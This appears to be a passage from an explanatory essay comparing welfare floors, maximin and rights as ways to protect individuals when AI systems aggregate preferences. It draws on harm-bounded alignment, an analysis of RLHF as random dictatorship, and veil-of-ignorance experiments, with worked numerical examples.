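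Maximin amounts to setting the floor at the highest level any option can meet. A lower, fixed floor avoids maximin's worst results. With a floor of 10, the adviser would not take $180,000 from Ben and Cleo to give Ana one more dollar, because she has already reached the floor and the total would fall.

Floors can also differ between people. A designer could cap each household's loss at 5% of its present income, which would rule out Q, where Ana loses 20%, and R, where Cleo loses 7.5%. Such a cap protects whatever people already have, whereas a common floor protects people who have little. A common floor of 15, for example, would require Cleo's loss.

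Rights work differently from both because they protect a claim rather than a level of welfare. If someone steals Cleo's ring, she stays far above any plausible floor, but the thief has violated her right. If a drought halves Ana's income, she may fall below the floor without anyone violating her rights. Ana can also waive a right, as she does if she gives away her own ring, but a floor blocks a loss even if she would agree to it.

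### Welfare as an inner product

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply floors to AI systems that make many decisions affecting many people. They assume that each decision is between two options, and that a person's utility from each option is a weighted sum of that option's features. Let θₙ be the list of person n's weights, and let α be the list of differences between the first option's features and the second's. Choosing the first option over the second then gains person n the inner product α·θₙ, which is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight.

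If the system picks the first option with probability p, its impact vector is

ψ = the average of α(p − ½) over all the decisions it will face.

Person n's welfare, compared with what she would get if the system tossed a coin each time, is

Uₙ = θₙ·ψ.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo use a chatbot that receives two kinds of request equally often. For the first kind, the chatbot's two possible answers differ by 2 units of detail, and for the second, by 2 units of warmth. The impact vector then has two entries, which are the probabilities of choosing the more detailed answer and the warmer answer, each minus ½. Ana's weights are −4 for detail and 1 for warmth, while Ben and Cleo each have weights of 3 for detail and 1 for warmth.

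The sum of their welfare is highest when the chatbot always gives the detailed answer and always gives the warm one, for an impact of (½, ½). Ben and Cleo each get 2, but Ana gets −1.5, so she would be better off with a chatbot that answered at random. Requiring everyone's welfare to be at least 0 prevents this. Under that limit, the chatbot with the highest total always gives the warm answer but gives the detailed one only 62.5% of the time. Ana's welfare rises to 0, Ben's and Cleo's each fall to 0.875, and the total falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

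Because welfare is linear in ψ, a developer can find this solution by linear programming, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the method harm-bounded alignment. They prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that each impact inside it corresponds to one setting of the model's relevant parameters. A developer can therefore choose the welfare consequences first and then work out which model produces them.

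### A binding floor as extra weight

A floor is binding if the system would otherwise breach it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a solution with floors also maximises a weighted sum without them, in which only people with binding floors receive extra weight. In the chatbot example, Ana's weight rises from 1 to 1.5. Her dislike of detail then counts as −6, which cancels Ben's and Cleo's combined liking of +6. The extra 0.5 is also the amount by which total welfare falls for each unit her floor rises, so raising her from −1.5 to 0 reduces the total by 0.75.

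A distributional weight fixed in advance doesn't limit how much Ana can lose, whereas a floor sets that limit and the programme calculates the weight needed to enforce it. This matters for a strong optimiser, which might find a policy that benefits Cleo so much that it outweighs Ana's loss at any weight chosen in advance. With a floor, Ana's weight would rise as far as necessary to keep her from falling below it.

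The extra weight does not replace the floor, however, because no weight makes 62.5% the single best rate of detailed answers, as the floor does. At a weight of exactly 1.5, the weighted sum is the same however often the chatbot gives detailed answers. At 1.49 the best chatbot always gives them, and at 1.51 it never does.

The budget example shows a further limitation. The adviser would not choose P whatever extra weight it gave Ana, because Q has the highest weighted sum when her weight is below 4.2 and R does when it is above. If the adviser could randomise, and the floor of 10 applied to expected income, it would choose Q with 80% probability and R with 20%, for an expected total of 231.6, compared with 218 under P. Ana's expected income would be exactly 10, but she would have an 80% chance of getting only 8. Welfare in harm-bounded alignment is likewise an average over decisions, so the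 floor allows a heavy loss in one decision if the others make up for it. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers thousands of minor questions, but not for a system that decides once whether someone gets an operation.

### RLHF as a random labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues also use the impact vector to describe RLHF. If the requests used in training match those the model later receives, the fitted model has the same impact as a much simpler procedure that picks one of each request's labellers at random and gives the answer she chose. This is because fitting is complete when the predicted average feature differences equal those in the labels, and that average determines the impact. The two procedures may give different answers to individual requests, but everyone's average welfare is the same.

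In the earlier case of 60% against 40%, with error-free labels, a random labeller would pick A 60% of the time, giving a mean utility of 0.74, compared with 0.94 if the model always gave B. The equivalence holds for a model that answers with the fitted reward's probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a light penalty produces the majority's answer more often than those probabilities would, which in this case lowers mean utility further.

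If labellers make no mistakes, none of them can gain by lying to this kind of system, because a false label only raises the probability of the answer the labeller likes less. Borda counting could be manipulated because the model always gave the top-scoring answer. When labels are noisy and stronger preferences produce more consistent labels, people can again gain by exaggerating their preferences.

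If each person also supplies the same share of the labels for every request, error-free RLHF becomes a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what she would do. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

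### What floors cost in four sets of choices

To see how closely real preferences resemble the worst case, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a utility function to each person's choices in four data sets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved in the food charity 412 Food Rescue chose who should receive donations. The third came from Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains annotators' choices between language models' answers, and the analysis used choices from 2,387 of them.

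In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the fitted utilities predicted correctly. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people favouring each option, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The last column shows how far total welfare under a random dictatorship falls below the highest possible total, as a share of that total.

| Data set | Accuracy | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
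|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are substantial but far from the worst case, and they are smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much they mattered. In the other two datasets, they often also disagreed about which features were good.

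In the Community Alignment data, maximising total welfare, RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than they would have been with a model that answered at random. Floors removed this harm but lowered mean welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of the loss in mean welfare came from a small number of annotators with binding floors, and leaving any one of them out would have made everyone else better off. The same thing happened when the floor let each annotator lose at most 5% of the best she could achieve.

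These results measure how much floors reduce total welfare, but they are not evidence that floors would protect people in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated welfare from the same fitted utilities that they used to set the constraints, so the floors were bound to hold. On Moral Machine, those utilities predicted a person's choices only 10 percentage points better than a coin toss, so a floor there would be based on a poor estimate of what that person wants. "Welfare" here also means agreement with the system's decisions. In the kidney data, the floors protect survey respondents, and patients who receive no kidney do not appear in the calculation.

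Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only approximately if the features they use omit something people care about, or if training changes how the model represents its options. The developer also has to know roughly which requests the system will receive. In their tests, a system that assumed straight-line utilities when the true ones were curved lost at most 4% of the achievable total.

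### Floors for separate parts of a life

A floor on overall welfare allows a gain in one part of a person's life to compensate for a loss in another. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* rejects this. It proposes "constrained pluralism", which permits trade-offs above agreed floors but restricts trade-offs below them, whether between people, parts of one life or generations.

It describes four kinds of floor. Basic floors cover health, material security and protection from severe isolation. Agency floors cover freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, and the ability to leave a system or appeal to a human. Distributional floors stop small gains to many people from hiding severe harm to a minority. Planetary floors protect the ecological conditions people depend on. If a system raised Ana's income to 18 by manipulating her into work she would otherwise refuse, it would meet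 an income floor of 15 but breach the agency floor.

The proposal allows several ways to enforce floors, including hard limits, strict priority, vetoes and steep penalties. Penalties differ from the others because a large enough gain can outweigh them. Deducting 5 points for each thousand dollars a household fell below 10 would still leave Q ahead of P by 228 to 218. The penalty would have to exceed 10 points to put P ahead, and even then a larger gain for Cleo could outweigh it. The proposal includes no formal model, so it does not show how to proceed when two floors conflict. Conflicts become more likely as the number of floors grows.

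### What people choose behind a veil

Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which member of society she will be, chooses the highest average. Rawls expected people behind such a "veil of ignorance" to choose the highest minimum (maximin) instead. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 experiments that tested both predictions on groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group discussed four rules for dividing income: the highest average, the highest minimum, the highest average with a floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. In most versions, each student then received a random income from a distribution that fitted the group's rule.

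Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average alone, and one chose the highest minimum. In the discussions, group members often weighed a wish that nobody should go hungry against a worry that a high floor would discourage work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer cite the philosopher Richard Hare's comparison with insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but this does not mean they would give up every other advantage to make their worst outcome slightly better.

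Groups agreed on the form of the rule but set different floors, which averaged $10,269 a year in Manitoba, $11,272 in Florida and $19,733 in Poland. In the budget example, Manitoba's floor selects P, Florida's selects R, and none of the four options meets Poland's. It was easier for groups to agree on a "floor" because the term can mean anything from almost no constraint to something close to maximin.

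Later experiments have also found little support for maximin. About 14% of subjects followed it in a study by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), and 9% in a study by Stefan Traub and colleagues (2005). When researchers repeated the group design with 470 people at two American sites, the rule with a floor had an average rank of 1.6 out of 4, and 11% of participants ranked maximin first. Rawls later accepted that improving general well-being while guaranteeing everyone a sufficient level was a reasonable liberal conception of justice, though he still preferred his own.

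In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,508 people, recruited online across five studies, to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Participants played a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of unequal quality. The assistant could either help the worst-placed players or maximise the total harvest by helping the best-placed. Some participants chose the principle before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

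In the first study, the odds that participants would choose to help the worst-placed were 9.3 times as high when they did not know their own field. The ratio was 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest studies, which probably give better estimates of the effect, and 4.5 in a study that told participants the other players were bots. The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no significant effect.

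In the second study, Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would keep to a choice that no longer suited them, by assigning participants to new fields and asking them to choose again. Some participants who had chosen to help the worst-placed would now gain from the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. People who chose without knowing their field also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and mentioning fairness predicted choices much better than attitudes to risk did. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifications rather than causes.

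These results suggest that people want an AI system to protect those at the bottom, but they do not show that people prefer maximin to a floor. Weidinger and colleagues offered no principle with a floor, and they recommend testing one. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered one, participants almost never chose maximin. The assistant in Weidinger and colleagues' game also only added trees, so nobody had to decide whether to make one player worse off to help another.

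### Baselines, vetoes and impossible floors

Harm-bounded alignment needs a baseline for measuring harm. A floor of 0 compares each person's welfare with what they would get from a model that answers at random, which is rarely what they would otherwise have had. Suppose the old chatbot always gave warm answers without much detail, so that Ana's welfare was 2.5. The new chatbot could reduce her welfare to 0 without breaching the floor. Setting her floor at 2.5 would keep the old chatbot in place forever and leave Ben and Cleo at −1 each. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes comparing a system with what would happen without it or with the best alternative, but those baselines can also give different answers.

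Floors can give people with extreme preferences something close to a veto. Suppose Ana cares about almost nothing except avoiding detail, so that her weight on warmth is 0.1 instead of 1. To keep her welfare at 0, the chatbot can give detailed answers only 51.25% of the time, and Ben's and Cleo's welfare falls to about 0.54 each. The floor also gives Ana a reason to understate her weight on warmth, because if her true weight is 1 and she reports 0.1, her welfare is 0.45 instead of 0. Multiplying all her weights by ten would give her more influence over the total but would not change what the floor requires, because a floor of 0 depends only on the relative sizes of her weights. The floor would also protect someone whose strongest wish was for the chatbot to insult other people, unless the designer excluded such wishes.

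Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a softer constraint, based on what they call public spirit, which allows a person to lose in proportion to what society gains. With γ between 0 and 1, it requires

(1 − γ) × her loss ≤ γ × the average gain.

At γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. In the budget example, Q costs Ana 2 and raises average income by 9.3, so the constraint allows Q once γ reaches about 0.18. Raising γ weakens the veto, but only by assuming that Ana is public-spirited enough to accept the loss, and a designer who sets γ at 0.2 assumes this whether or not it is true.

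A system can always meet a floor of 0 by answering at random, but an absolute floor may be impossible to meet, so the designer must decide in advance what happens when every option breaches it. Suppose the floor is 15, two households have incomes of 5 and 10, and the government has 5 to give away. Minimising the number of households below the floor would mean giving the money to the richer one, raising it to 15. Maximin would mean giving it to the poorer one. Minimising the total shortfall would not favour either household, because the shortfall falls by 5 either way.

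Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that their method gives power to whoever sets the floors, and they leave open who that should be. They add that RLHF already distributes harm according to who labels the data, only less visibly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* calls for constitutional, democratic and professional justification of each floor. A vote would not necessarily reflect concern for the people a floor protects. If the three households voted on floors of 8, 10 and 15, the floor of 10 would beat each of the others by two votes to one. Ben would cast a deciding vote both times, and he would choose 10 because he gets an extra $2,000 under P, regardless of what P did for Ana.
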